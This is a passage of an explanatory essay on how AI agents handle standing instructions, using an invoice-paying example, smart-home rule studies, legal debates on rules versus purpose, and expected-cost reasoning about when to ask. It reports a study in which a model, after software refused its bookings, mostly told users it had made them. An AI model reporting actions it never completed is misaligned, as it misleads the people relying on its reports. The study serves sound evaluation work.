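Some of these rules would be harmful if an agent applied them to payments. One reply per sender per week works because the sender would learn nothing new from a second reply, but one payment per sender per week would leave a second genuine invoice unpaid. An agent that ignored automatic mail might pay none of Acme's invoices, because Acme's billing software probably sends them automatically. RFC 5230 also allows software to discard its record of whom it has answered when the user edits the script. For out-of-office replies, this results in one extra email, but an agent that discarded its record of payments whenever the giver reworded the instruction might pay for March twice.

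These defaults seem reasonable for agents in general. When an agent saves an instruction, it should decide what counts as one occasion and keep its record by occasion, as a handle does. It shouldn't answer an automatic message with another message unless the giver wants it to. Otherwise, Acme's system could acknowledge the agent's "Thanks, paid today", and the agent might then acknowledge that reply. The agent should also mark its own automatic emails as automatic, especially if it sends them from the giver's ordinary account, because other software can't otherwise recognise them.

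The agent also needs a limit on how often it acts, in case the other checks fail. For a supplier that bills monthly, the limit could be two payments a month. Out-of-office software drops anything over its limit, and Claude Code does much the same with GitHub events, but a payment agent should hold the extra invoice and tell whoever gave the instruction.

Language-model agents make loops harder to detect because they word each reply differently. Two of them could exchange thanks for weeks without ever sending the same reply twice. Counting messages by recipient and topic is safer than looking for repeated text. A few rounds may be useful, for instance if the agent is querying a wrong total with Acme's billing system, so it might send up to five messages before asking the instruction's giver to step in.

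### Finished work that comes up again

All of this depends on the agent acting on its own records. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested how firmly a record has to control a language model. In the simulated projects, a user gives an agent a purchasing plan, such as one with ten steps, and then asks for the steps out of order over 44 turns. The plan says that each step happens once unless the user explicitly orders a repeat.

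Each project contains several traps. The user twice brings up a finished step again with a new work-order number but doesn't order a redo, and once orders a redo and explains why. The agent succeeds only if it handles the whole project correctly, so needlessly repeating a single step counts as failure. Each success rate in the table is based on 128 ten-step projects.

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
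|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| A direct instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The same instruction, plus software that blocks wrong actions | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Agents often repeated finished work even after seeing an accurate record of it. In one project, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. Zhang and colleagues call this the fresh-order hazard, because the agent treats a new request for finished work as a fresh order. Acme's reminder presents the same hazard because it closely resembles a new bill.

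The models could usually tell the difference when that was all they had to do. In the two set-ups with direct instructions, the same model was asked in a separate call which step the user meant and whether they wanted it redone. It identified at least 99% of the real redo orders, with no false positives. The models seem to have difficulty using that judgement while also doing the work.

Stating the rule helps. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 projects when the plan said that each step happens once, but in only 16 of 32 when it didn't. Some of those failures are understandable, because a person might also take a new request with a new order number for a new order. A standing instruction can easily include "Pay each invoice once, even if Acme sends it again", though the table shows that weaker models may not follow it.

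People also repeat finished work. In *Whoops, I Did It Again*, Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) asked 145 adults to press Q whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer", while doing another task. The researchers then told them that the Q-pressing part was over. When the words came up again, 10% of the younger adults and 26% of the older ones pressed Q at least once. *Failing to Forget* (Scullin and Bugg, 2013) found such errors in about a quarter of participants.

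Most of the errors in the 2012 study came from people who were doing the same task and saw the words on the same coloured background as before. In that group, older adults pressed Q on 44% of the later occasions and younger adults on 18%. In the other groups, the figure was never above 8%. People who made the mistake had spent about as long reading the message that the task was over as people who didn't. One participant explained that "the habit had been formed".

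Language models may repeat themselves for different reasons than people do, but the human results suggest testing an agent with repeats that look as much like the original as possible, such as the same invoice from the same address with the same subject line.

Blocking software can also cause failures. If its record wrongly marks a step as done, the agent never does that step. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of 0.8 errors per project into the record, success fell from 98% to 72%. Success also fell from 100% to 78% when another model reworded the user's requests, because the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step.

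On PM-Bench, where the main difficulty is recognising triggers, blocking did more harm than good. The smaller Qwen model scored 63% from the conversation alone and 55% when software enforced a judgement about which actions were due. This suggests that Acme should use ordinary software to block a second payment for invoice 1047, since payment records show whether it has been paid, and use the model to judge whether a document is an invoice.

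The agent also has to report honestly when the software blocks an action. The smaller model attempted 86 bookings that the software refused, and in 70 of those it replied as if it had made the booking. Telling the model about the refusal in the same turn eliminated the problem. Without such a notice, the agent could tell the person who gave the instruction that an invoice was paid when the software had held it back.

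### A lamp that turns itself off

One rule can also trigger another. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a home in which one rule unlocks the door when the user comes near, and another turns off the security camera when the door unlocks. These rules form a chain, so the camera stops recording when the user comes home. If the last rule in a chain triggers the first, the chain is a loop.

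For example, one member of a household tells an agent, "Whenever the living room is darker than 50 lux, turn on the lamp." (Lux is a unit of brightness.) Another wants to save electricity and says, "Whenever it's brighter than 100 lux, turn the lamp off." The lamp adds 150 lux.

| Time | Sensor reading | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00:00 | 40 lux | Turns the lamp on |
| 20:00:01 | 190 lux | Turns the lamp off |
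| 20:00:02 | 40 lux | Turns the lamp on |
| 20:00:03 | 190 lux | Turns the lamp off |

Acting once per stretch of darkness doesn't help here, because the room becomes dark again every two seconds. Each instruction is sensible by itself. The loop exists only because the lamp shines on the sensor, which neither instruction mentions.

If the lamp comes on below $a$ lux, goes off above $b$ lux and adds $\ell$ lux of its own, the loop can't occur as long as

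$$b \ge a + \ell$$

Here, $b$ has to be at least 200. The lamp then goes off only when the daylight alone is above 50 lux, so the first rule doesn't turn it back on. Since this changes a number that someone chose, the agent should explain the problem and suggest the new figure.

Problems between rules seem to be common. *TAPInspector* (2022) describes a checking tool that found 533 violations related to rule interaction in 1,108 real smart-home apps. But some of what such tools flag may be harmless. McCall and colleagues surveyed 447 smart-home users and found that they didn't always see the patterns researchers warn about as undesirable. People often want one rule to trigger another, so an agent should usually ask before removing such a chain.

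### Which rule wins

Two rules can also conflict without forming a loop. In another example from McCall and colleagues, one rule locks Bob's door at 7 p.m. and another unlocks it when he arrives home. He comes home at 8 p.m. and assumes the first rule will lock the door behind him, but 7 p.m. has already passed, so the door stays unlocked.

Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, proposed settling such conflicts by priority. Their example is a front door with four features, listed here from highest priority to lowest:

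1. Someone locks or unlocks the door at its control panel, and this setting holds for one minute.
2. The door locks while sensors detect a possible intruder.
3. The door unlocks for three minutes when a resident's car arrives.
4. The door stays locked at night.

The highest-ranked feature that currently applies controls the lock. If none applies, the lock stays as it is. The panel outranks the intruder alarm because the alarm will often be false, and because in a real emergency someone may need to let a resident in.

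Priorities alone don't stop an overruled request from taking effect later. For example, a resident drives home just as a squirrel sets off the intruder sensors, so the front door stays locked. The resident walks round to the back, sees the squirrel and goes in that way. When the alarm clears, the front door unlocks by itself because the three minutes aren't over. The solution is to cancel a person's request as soon as something overrules it. An agent could make the same mistake if a daily spending limit blocked a deposit that the giver had asked it to pay. The giver might pay by card instead, and the agent would then pay the deposit again the next morning, when the limit resets.

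In a small pilot, 20 employees of a large company read a 350-word manual for the door and predicted its state in 20 scenarios. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Locked or Not?*, Yarosh and Zave (2017) studied what people expect when such features interact. In one scenario, someone drives home with a carful of groceries and is still carrying bags in five minutes later. Yarosh reports in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* that 87% of people wrongly predicted whether the door would be locked, and that nobody got every question in the study right.

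Under the 2015 design, the door is unlocked. The three minutes are over, but nothing has locked it since, and an ordinary door would behave the same way. There were only two possible answers and 87% of answers were wrong, which is far worse than guessing, so people must have had a definite expectation. Yarosh suggests they expect an automatic lock to err on the side of locking.

If people think about payments in the same way, they will expect the agent not to pay when "pay Acme's invoices" conflicts with "don't spend more than $1,000 this month". The evidence is about one door, so applying it to payments is a stretch, but not paying is a sensible default, provided the agent tells whoever gave the instructions that a bill is waiting.

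### Stating what should never happen

People can avoid some of these problems by saying what should stay true instead of writing every rule. In *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019), the main example is someone who wants a window closed when it rains. The obvious rule, "if it begins to rain, close the window", fails if somebody opens the window during the shower. With AutoTap, the user states only that rain and an open window should never occur together. In the logic that the system uses, this is

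$$G(\text{raining} \rightarrow \text{window closed})$$

where $G$ means "at all times".

AutoTap then maps every situation the devices can be in and every event that leads from one to another. Here there are four situations, and the forbidden one is rain with the window open. It can arise only if rain starts while the window is open or the window opens while it is raining. AutoTap writes a rule for each of these events that closes the window. It leaves everything else alone, so the window can still open on a dry day. If one of the user's existing rules causes the problem, AutoTap narrows that rule so that it no longer fires in the rain.

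In a study with 78 people, each participant worked on 7 of 14 tasks, using either ordinary rules or AutoTap's statements. Participants using statements gave more correct answers on all 14 tasks, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. The gain was largest where a correct answer needed several rules. When the task was to keep a robot vacuum cleaner from getting caught in the drawstring of open curtains, fewer than 5% of participants using rules wrote both necessary rules, while more than 55% of those using statements wrote a correct one. The researchers based the tasks on wishes people had expressed as statements, which probably favoured AutoTap.

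AutoTap produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct statements that participants wrote. But people can get the statement wrong. A common mistake in the vacuum task was to say that open curtains and a running vacuum should "always occur together", which would start the vacuum whenever someone opened the curtains. In a study by McCall and colleagues, over 90% of people wrote a suitable statement for some scenarios, but nobody did for others.

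For the Acme instruction, the giver might say, "Never pay Acme more than I owe." This covers the reminder, the corrected copy and an old invoice that Acme sends again next year, without the giver having to anticipate them. However, AutoTap's new rules act just after something has gone wrong. That is fine when a window stays open in the rain for a second, but an agent that handles money has to check that a payment complies with the giver's statement before making it.

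## Following the wording or the purpose in unforeseen cases

Acme sends a $4,000 invoice for a year's printer supplies, ten times its usual bill. The instruction's wording covers this invoice, but its purpose, which was to spare the giver from handling small monthly bills, may not. The giver may have accepted Acme's offer of a year's supplies by phone last week, or may never have heard of it.

The opposite happens if the giver wrote "pay the invoices that come from billing@acme.example" and the usual $400 bill comes from a new address, accounts@acme.example. The wording leaves out a bill that the giver wanted the agent to pay.

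An agent that follows the wording pays the first invoice and ignores the second, while one that follows the purpose would probably do the reverse. Legal philosophers have argued about the same choice for decades, because judges also have to apply rules to cases that the rule-makers never considered.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known version of the argument is a 1958 exchange between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines it in detail. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles and roller skates. He thought judges had to ask what the law ought to be only when a case fell in the penumbra. Fuller replied with the example of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the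 park as a war memorial. He concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

Schauer thinks the truck undermines Fuller's conclusion. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have seen a difficulty, because poppies aren't vehicles. The truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" has a meaning independent of the rule's purpose. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is asleep, so the wording covers him even though the purpose doesn't. The wording wouldn't cover someone who moved into the waiting room but stayed awake all night.

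Schauer also separates cases where the language is unclear from cases where it is clear but the result is bad. Acme might send a "pro forma invoice", which is usually a quotation laid out like a bill. The agent can settle that case by learning how people in business use the term. The $4,000 invoice is harder because it is an invoice under any definition.

A longer instruction would help only up to a point. Schauer recalls the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's argument that even a precise term can become vague when something unexpected happens. J.L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. The person giving the instruction can add a spending limit and a rule about quotations, and Acme can still do something that neither covers.

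Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisiting Hart v. Fuller*, sees a strong consensus among legal theorists that Hart was right that rules have a core meaning people can grasp without considering the purpose. Someone can agree with this and still think the truck should stay in the park. Hart later accepted that a legal system could use purpose or intent to decide which cases fall in the core.

### Why a literal agent can do better

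A rule saves deliberation. Someone who tells an agent to pay Acme's toner bills has already decided that they should be paid, and doesn't want the agent to reconsider every month whether the toner is worth the money. An agent that weighed the instruction against every other consideration each time would be making the whole decision, when the person meant to delegate only the payment.

Rules also make the agent easier to predict. The giver can tell roughly what will happen if the agent follows the wording of "pay Acme's invoices", but not what purpose the agent will infer from it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave, defends explicit rules on similar grounds. It argues that specific guidance replaces many separate judgement calls and makes a model respond more consistently to similar requests.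 OpenAI also expects ambiguity to cause more serious problems as models grow more capable and act more on their own.

Schauer's main argument for following the wording is about who gets to make exceptions. People have to accept some bad results from rules because otherwise judges or police officers could rewrite the rules to suit their own idea of the best outcome, which may be mistaken. The agent's idea of the best outcome may be mistaken too. Suppose the wording gives the wrong result in one case out of every hundred. An agent that follows the purpose might avoid that mistake, but if it also wrongly withholds payment in two of the other 99 cases, it does worse overall than an agent that follows the wording.

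A supporter of following the purpose can reply that literal agents are less predictable than they look. The giver expects the agent to do what they meant, and a $4,000 payment would surprise most people far more than a question about it. The studies of smart-home rules also showed that people often misread rules that software follows to the letter, so being able to check the exact text protects the giver less than it seems to.

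### What people leave out

People leave out exceptions that they expect the listener to understand. Someone who asks a bookkeeper to pay Acme's invoices doesn't add "unless the goods never came", and the bookkeeper doesn't take the omission as permission to pay for missing goods. Schauer mentions an example from the jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, in which a law forbids drawing blood in the streets and a surgeon breaks it by performing an emergency operation. The lawmaker surely wouldn't have expected the surgeon to be prosecuted.

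Judges have often read such exceptions into the law. In an 1868 case that Schauer cites, the US Supreme Court held that a ban on obstructing the mail didn't apply to an officer who arrested a mail carrier. In 1892 it held that a church could hire a pastor from abroad despite a law against paying for foreign workers' passage. In the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the inheritance statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

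These cases show that trained readers can agree on what a text means and still disagree about whether to follow it. They don't show how often judges put purpose first, because they are famous for being unusual. Schauer quotes the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who said that litigated cases are to ordinary disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is to normal life. Nearly all of Acme's invoices will likewise be ordinary, and following the wording will give the same result as following the purpose.

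The main difficulty with unspoken exceptions is that the listener has to know enough to supply them. A bookkeeper who has worked for the giver for years knows whether they would buy a year's supplies in advance. OpenAI points out that a model rarely has full information about the user's situation and has to rely on what is available in the current interaction. It may have access to an invoice for $4,000 but not to the phone call in which the giver agreed to it.

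Appeals to purpose also need a limit. According to Schauer, Hart conceded only that the purpose of a particular rule might replace its wording. Hart would almost certainly have objected to a judge who set aside both for broader ideas of justice or good policy. The same limit suits an agent, which can ask whether the person who gave the instruction meant it to cover a $4,000 prepayment. It shouldn't refuse to pay an ordinary bill because it has found cheaper toner elsewhere, although it could mention the toner.

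An agent can usually message the giver to ask what to do in an unforeseen case. The legal debate leaves out this option, which is not open to a judge who would need to ask the legislature of 1889 how to treat a grandson who commits murder.

### Pay, hold or ask

A useful way to choose among these options dates from 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a Microsoft research system called LookOut. It read the email that a user had just opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. It chose by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If $G$ means that the user has the goal in question, $A$ is the action, $E$ is the evidence and $u$ is the value of an outcome, the expected utility of acting is

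$$eu(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A,G) + \big[1-p(G \mid E)\big]\,u(A,\neg G)$$

LookOut calculated the same kind of sum for doing nothing and for asking, and the option with the highest total was best.

For Acme, it is easier to count costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the giver wants the agent to pay, $W$ the cost of a wrong payment, $L$ the cost of holding back a payment that the giver wanted, and $q$ the cost of a question. If the giver answers questions promptly and correctly, the expected costs are

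$$\text{pay} = (1-p)\,W \qquad \text{hold} = p\,L \qquad \text{ask} = q$$

Suppose there is a 97% chance that the giver wants the $4,000 invoice paid. A wrong payment would cost $5,000, counting the lost money and the trouble that follows. The late fee is $50, and a question takes $2 worth of the giver's time. The table compares this invoice with a $20 bill and with the $400 bill from the new address, keeping the late fee and the cost of a question the same.

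| Bill | Chance that payment is wanted | Cost of a wrong payment | Pay | Hold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000, usual address | 97% | $5,000 | $150.00 | $48.50 | $2.00 |
| $20, usual address | 97% | $20 | $0.60 | $48.50 | $2.00 |
| $400, new address | 90% | $400 | $40.00 | $45.00 | $2.00 |

The agent should ask about the $4,000 invoice even though it is almost sure that the giver wants it paid. It should pay the $20 bill without asking. The giver is less likely to want the bill from the new address paid, because it might be a forgery, and the agent should ask about that one too. Paying and holding that bill are nearly equally good choices, so someone who considered only those two options could argue about the wording at length and gain little.

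The size of the bill matters less than whether the agent can undo the payment. If Acme would refund a mistaken $4,000 payment within a day, the mistake might cause the person who gave the instruction only $30 worth of annoyance. The expected cost of paying would then be 90 cents, and the agent should pay without asking.

### How sure the agent has to be

With three options there are two thresholds. Asking is the best choice as long as

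$$\frac{q}{L} < p < 1-\frac{q}{W}$$

For the $4,000 invoice, that means any chance between 4% and 99.96%. The agent doesn't need a good estimate, because it should ask at both 60% and 97%. For the $20 bill, the upper threshold is 90%, so the agent should pay at 97% and ask at 85%. An estimate is more likely to fall on the wrong side of that threshold, but the mistake would cost only a dollar or so.

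Overconfidence is much more dangerous. If the agent is 99.99% sure about the $4,000 invoice when it should be 97% sure, it pays, at an expected cost of $150, although asking would have cost only $2. Experience won't easily correct this, because an agent that was right 99.96% of the time would make one mistake in 2,500 invoices, and Acme, which sends twelve a year, would take more than two centuries to send that many.

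LookOut's task was easier because people arrange meetings often. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from each user's actions. But an unforeseen case has, almost by definition, few past examples, so the agent has to reason from related facts, such as whether whoever gave the instruction has ever prepaid a supplier. It has no obvious way to turn those facts into a reliable percentage.

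The person giving the instruction can avoid much of this by setting the threshold. LookOut let users specify either the value of each outcome or the probabilities at which it would ask and at which it would act. Few people could say whether they want their agent to be 99.5% or 99.96% sure, but most could say "ask me about anything over $1,000". A dollar limit is also part of the wording, so the giver can check it later.

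### When questions stop working

The $2 figure assumes that the person who gave the instruction reads the question, which becomes less likely when the agent asks too often. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming every request automatically.

This habit affects the arithmetic. If the giver approves a fraction $h$ of questions without reading them, some wrong payments go through anyway, and the expected cost of asking becomes

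$$q + h\,(1-p)\,W$$

Asking about the $4,000 invoice costs $17 if the giver approves one question in ten without checking, and $77 if they approve half that way. Above about 31%, asking costs more than holding the payment back. Each trivial question about a $20 bill therefore makes the question about the $4,000 invoice less useful. The sums in the table leave out this effect because they treat each bill separately.

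The giver may also not answer. If the agent asks about the $4,000 invoice, hears nothing and lets the due date pass, the expected cost is $50.50, much less than if it had paid without asking. But suppose the bill is an insurance premium, and missing it would leave the giver with $10,000 of uninsured damage. Not paying would then cost $9,700 on average and paying still only $150, so the agent should pay if it has no answer by the deadline. When it asks, the agent should also say what it will do if it gets no answer, such as "I'll leave this unpaid unless you tell me otherwise" or "I'll pay this on Friday unless you stop me".

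Horvitz offers some ways to make questions less disruptive. LookOut considered how busy the user was and waited before offering help, for longer if the email was long. An agent can wait much longer when an invoice isn't due for thirty days, and it could put five questions into one message on Friday. LookOut also did less when it was less sure. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The agent could similarly prepare the $4,000 payment and leave it for the giver to approve, with the reason for the delay shown beside the button.

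The agent should also avoid asking the same thing twice. Schauer describes how judges in common-law systems, where much of the law comes from past decisions, change such rules as they apply them. A judge faced with the truck would change "no vehicles in the park" to "no vehicles in the park except for war memorials". An agent could do the same with the giver's consent. After the giver answers its question, it might suggest changing the instruction to "pay Acme's invoices up to $1,000, and ask about larger ones". The instruction would then match what the agent does, and the giver could still read it.

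The agent should be careful not to infer too much from one answer. "Yes, pay it" applies to this invoice and doesn't mean that whoever gave the instruction wants every future $4,000 invoice paid. Similarly, allowing one truck on a pedestal in a park doesn't open the park to traffic.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope of work. The October 2025 version of the Spec explains what that means in some detail, and several of its provisions are relevant to the two Acme invoices.

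Under that version, the assistant should consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid asking trivial questions. If an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise appears to intend, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything expensive or harmful. When the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise the expected harm from irreversible mistakes, which is close to Horvitz's approach with extra weight on what can't be undone. It should therefore ask the user about the $4,000 invoice.

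The provisions are stricter about going beyond the instruction. The assistant and the user should share an understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend and when it must check in. The assistant must then keep to that scope, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything. By this standard, an agent whose instruction names only billing@acme.example should get approval before it pays a bill from the new address.

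Together, these provisions let the purpose narrow an instruction but not widen it. This is sensible for payments, because the giver can still pay a bill that the agent has held back, while a payment to the wrong company may be unrecoverable. It works less well when doing nothing is dangerous. If someone says "call me whenever the smoke alarm goes off" and the carbon monoxide alarm goes off, the agent should call. A scope can allow for this by always permitting the agent to contact its user, since a needless call does little harm.

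The October 2025 version also requires every scope to have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. A "whenever" instruction with no end date doesn't meet this requirement, so the user would have to renew it periodically.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions are silent, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. For the $4,000 invoice, an old email in which the giver accepted Acme's offer would be good evidence of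 what the giver wants. The new version gives purpose more prominence, but perhaps not much more weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and found the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more openly on reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), explains that the document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Schauer's argument supports this division, since a fixed rule is worth its occasional bad results mainly where a mistaken exception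 would be very harmful. Under the constitution, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over being helpful when the two conflict. This gives an agent some reason to ask about a doubtful payment, although a $4,000 printer bill is far from the dangers Anthropic has in mind.

It is harder to find out how well models follow such guidance in doubtful cases. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's provisions as possible with a small number of examples. The company reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging the older models by later policies. But a few examples for each provision can't show much about where a model draws the line between a $400 invoice and a $4,000 one. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the examples in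 the new Spec itself have answers that several considerations already settle, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases.

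## When circumstances change after the instruction is given

The $4,000 invoice caused trouble because the person who gave the instruction never thought about it. An instruction can also go wrong in cases the person did think about if something has changed since, such as their choice of supplier.

An instruction is stale when it is still in force but the reason for it has gone or its terms no longer fit. This can happen suddenly, as when a contract ends, or through drift, a growing gap between what an unchanged instruction does and what its giver now wants. If Acme raises its price by 5% a month, the bill goes from $400 to $718 in a year, though no single invoice looks much different from the one before. An agent that compares each bill only with last month's will miss the drift, so it should also compare it with the bills from when the giver set up the instruction.

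### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Sign the agent could see |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Another company buys Acme | A new company name or bank account on the invoice |
| The giver's aims | The giver ends the contract | A cancellation email, or a first bill from another toner supplier |
| The meaning of a term | The giver changes department, so "my team" is now six other people | New names in the staff directory |
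| The tools | Someone renames a mail folder or a door sensor | An error message, or no firings at all |
| The agent | The provider switches to a new model | Different decisions in similar cases |

The sale of Acme may not matter, since the giver owes money for toner whoever owns the company. But if the giver's brother ran Acme and the giver paid early as a favour to him, the sale removes the reason for paying early. Even if the agent reads about the sale in the news, it can't work out how the sale affects the instruction unless it knows why the giver wanted prompt payment.

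Changes in the aims of the person who gave the instruction are the hardest for an agent to detect. If that person cancels by phone, the first sign may be a renewal invoice in June that looks like any other. Agents can easily mishandle even a written update, as PM-Bench's results on updated tasks showed.

The phrase "my team" can mean a fixed list of people or whoever fits the description when the agent acts. Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Whenever someone on my team submits an expense claim under $100, approve it," and then moves to another department. If the agent used a fixed list, it would keep approving claims from people who now report to someone else. Most such phrases, like "my landlord" or "the office", probably work as descriptions. But someone who says "send my team the baby photos whenever I post some" may well mean particular friends, and would still want them to get the photos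 after changing jobs. At set-up, the agent can record which people the phrase covers and where it found the list, and it can ask the user if the two readings later pick out different people.

Nothing in a standing instruction shows that the model following it has changed. GPT-5.2 gave needless reminders on TriggerBench far more often than GPT-4o did, so if a provider replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, the same saved prompt could produce many more of them. The new model would have no basis for detecting the increase, because it would have no record of how the old one behaved.

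### Rules that break quietly

Smart homes offer the best-documented examples of trouble with tools. In *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied 190 Home Assistant forum threads from March to August 2022. In each thread, a user had posted a rule and accepted an answer. In 129, the user needed help with a rule that didn't work.

One user wanted a rule to start when a fan switch changed from "Off" to "On". Home Assistant calls these states "off" and "on" and is case-sensitive, so the rule could never start. Of the 31 faults that were purely in the trigger, 15 were mismatches like this, where the rule specified the wrong data. This user had the wrong name from the beginning, but a rule that has worked for years can also stop working if an update changes the name of a state or someone renames the sensor.

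Devices also go offline temporarily. In another thread, a rule sent a message when the washing machine had used less than 0.1 watts for two minutes. The power sensor sometimes stopped reporting for a moment, and each time the readings returned, the rule sent another message, as if the machine had just become idle. The accepted fix was to require that the previous reading be a number. A third user had a light bulb that was supposed to come on at 3 p.m. but sometimes went offline at 2:59 and returned at 3:02. The fix was to add a trigger for when the bulb came back online between 3 and 5 p.m.

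Both fixes distinguish between nothing happening and being unable to tell what is happening. An agent monitoring an inbox needs to make the same distinction. "No invoices from Acme this month" and "I haven't been able to open your email since the 4th" call for different responses, and if the agent reports neither, the person who gave the instruction is left to assume that no invoices came. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users whose task has stopped responding to check for a pause, a pending approval or a lost connection to the app, but this only helps users who have noticed that the task stopped.

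Automatic checkers gave the forum's users little help. Anik and colleagues ran six of them, including Home Assistant's own, on the 129 faulty rules. Together, the checkers found 14 of the known faults and suggested no fixes. They reported only problems with format, such as indentation and quotation marks, and 45 of their 109 error reports were confusing. A tool that checks only format can't detect that a rule depends on a sensor its owner threw out last year. An agent could detect this by comparing each instruction with the current list of devices every night.

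The study doesn't count how many of the faults followed an update or a renamed device, so it is better evidence of what such faults look like than of how common they are. It also covers only people who noticed a problem. A rule that runs correctly but no longer serves a purpose is unlikely to lead to a forum thread. Suppose a forwarding rule sends Acme's invoices to Priya, who has left the company. If the company closes her mailbox, the emails bounce and the person who gave the instruction finds out. If somebody keeps the mailbox open for the handover, the rule keeps working and nobody reads the invoices.

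People may also be reluctant to change old rules. Anik and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 72 smart-home users said they feared breaking the system by writing code and struggled to recover when it failed.

### What agency law says about old instructions

Brokers, lawyers and employees also have to act on instructions from people who aren't there, sometimes long after the instructions were given. The law of agency covers such cases, in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act on their behalf. It is only an analogy here, because software isn't a person, but courts have worked on the problem for a long time.

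The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise much of the American law, and judges often follow them, although they don't have to. Under a general principle in the second Restatement, from 1958, agents may do only what they can reasonably infer that the principal wants. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, quotes the wording, which bases that inference on what the agent knows or should know "at the time he acts".

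The third Restatement has completely superseded the second, according to the American Law Institute's *Agency*, but it keeps the same idea. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. That authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives "when the agent determines how to act". DeMott, who was the Reporter for the third Restatement, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that the agent has to interpret instructions in light of the principal's "present wishes".

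Under section 3.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority also ends without revocation when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". By this standard, an agent that has read the giver's cancellation email has no authority to pay Acme's renewal in June, even though the giver never withdrew the instruction. An agent that has seen no sign of the cancellation still has authority to pay.

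The idea is older than the third Restatement. An Illinois opinion in the Caselaw Access Project cites the Institute's rule that agents can have notice that their authority has ended or is suspended without being told expressly. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of an agent who has orders to buy silver and learns that the price has doubled overnight. The agent might reasonably infer that the order is no longer in force, or is at least on hold until the principal has had a chance to reconsider.

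But a dramatic change doesn't always end an instruction. Chest of Books' *Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes the US Supreme Court's decision in *Williams v. Paine*. In 1859, Lieutenant Ransom and his wife gave someone a power of attorney connected with vacant land in Washington. The sale took place in late 1864 or early 1865, after the Civil War had begun. The court held that the outbreak of war doesn't automatically revoke every agency, and that whether it does depends on the circumstances. It considered the couple's reasons for selling, which a war would not remove: the land was unimproved, the taxes were a burden, and they wanted the money.

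Section 2.02 also requires the agent's view of the principal's objectives to fit what the principal has communicated and what a reasonable person would infer from "the circumstances creating the agency". One way to apply this to software is for the agent to use current facts but keep the instruction's original purpose until the giver says something that changes it. The agent should use what it now knows about Acme's ownership, prices and contract. It shouldn't decide in month nine that the instruction was really about saving money if nothing the giver said or did suggests that.

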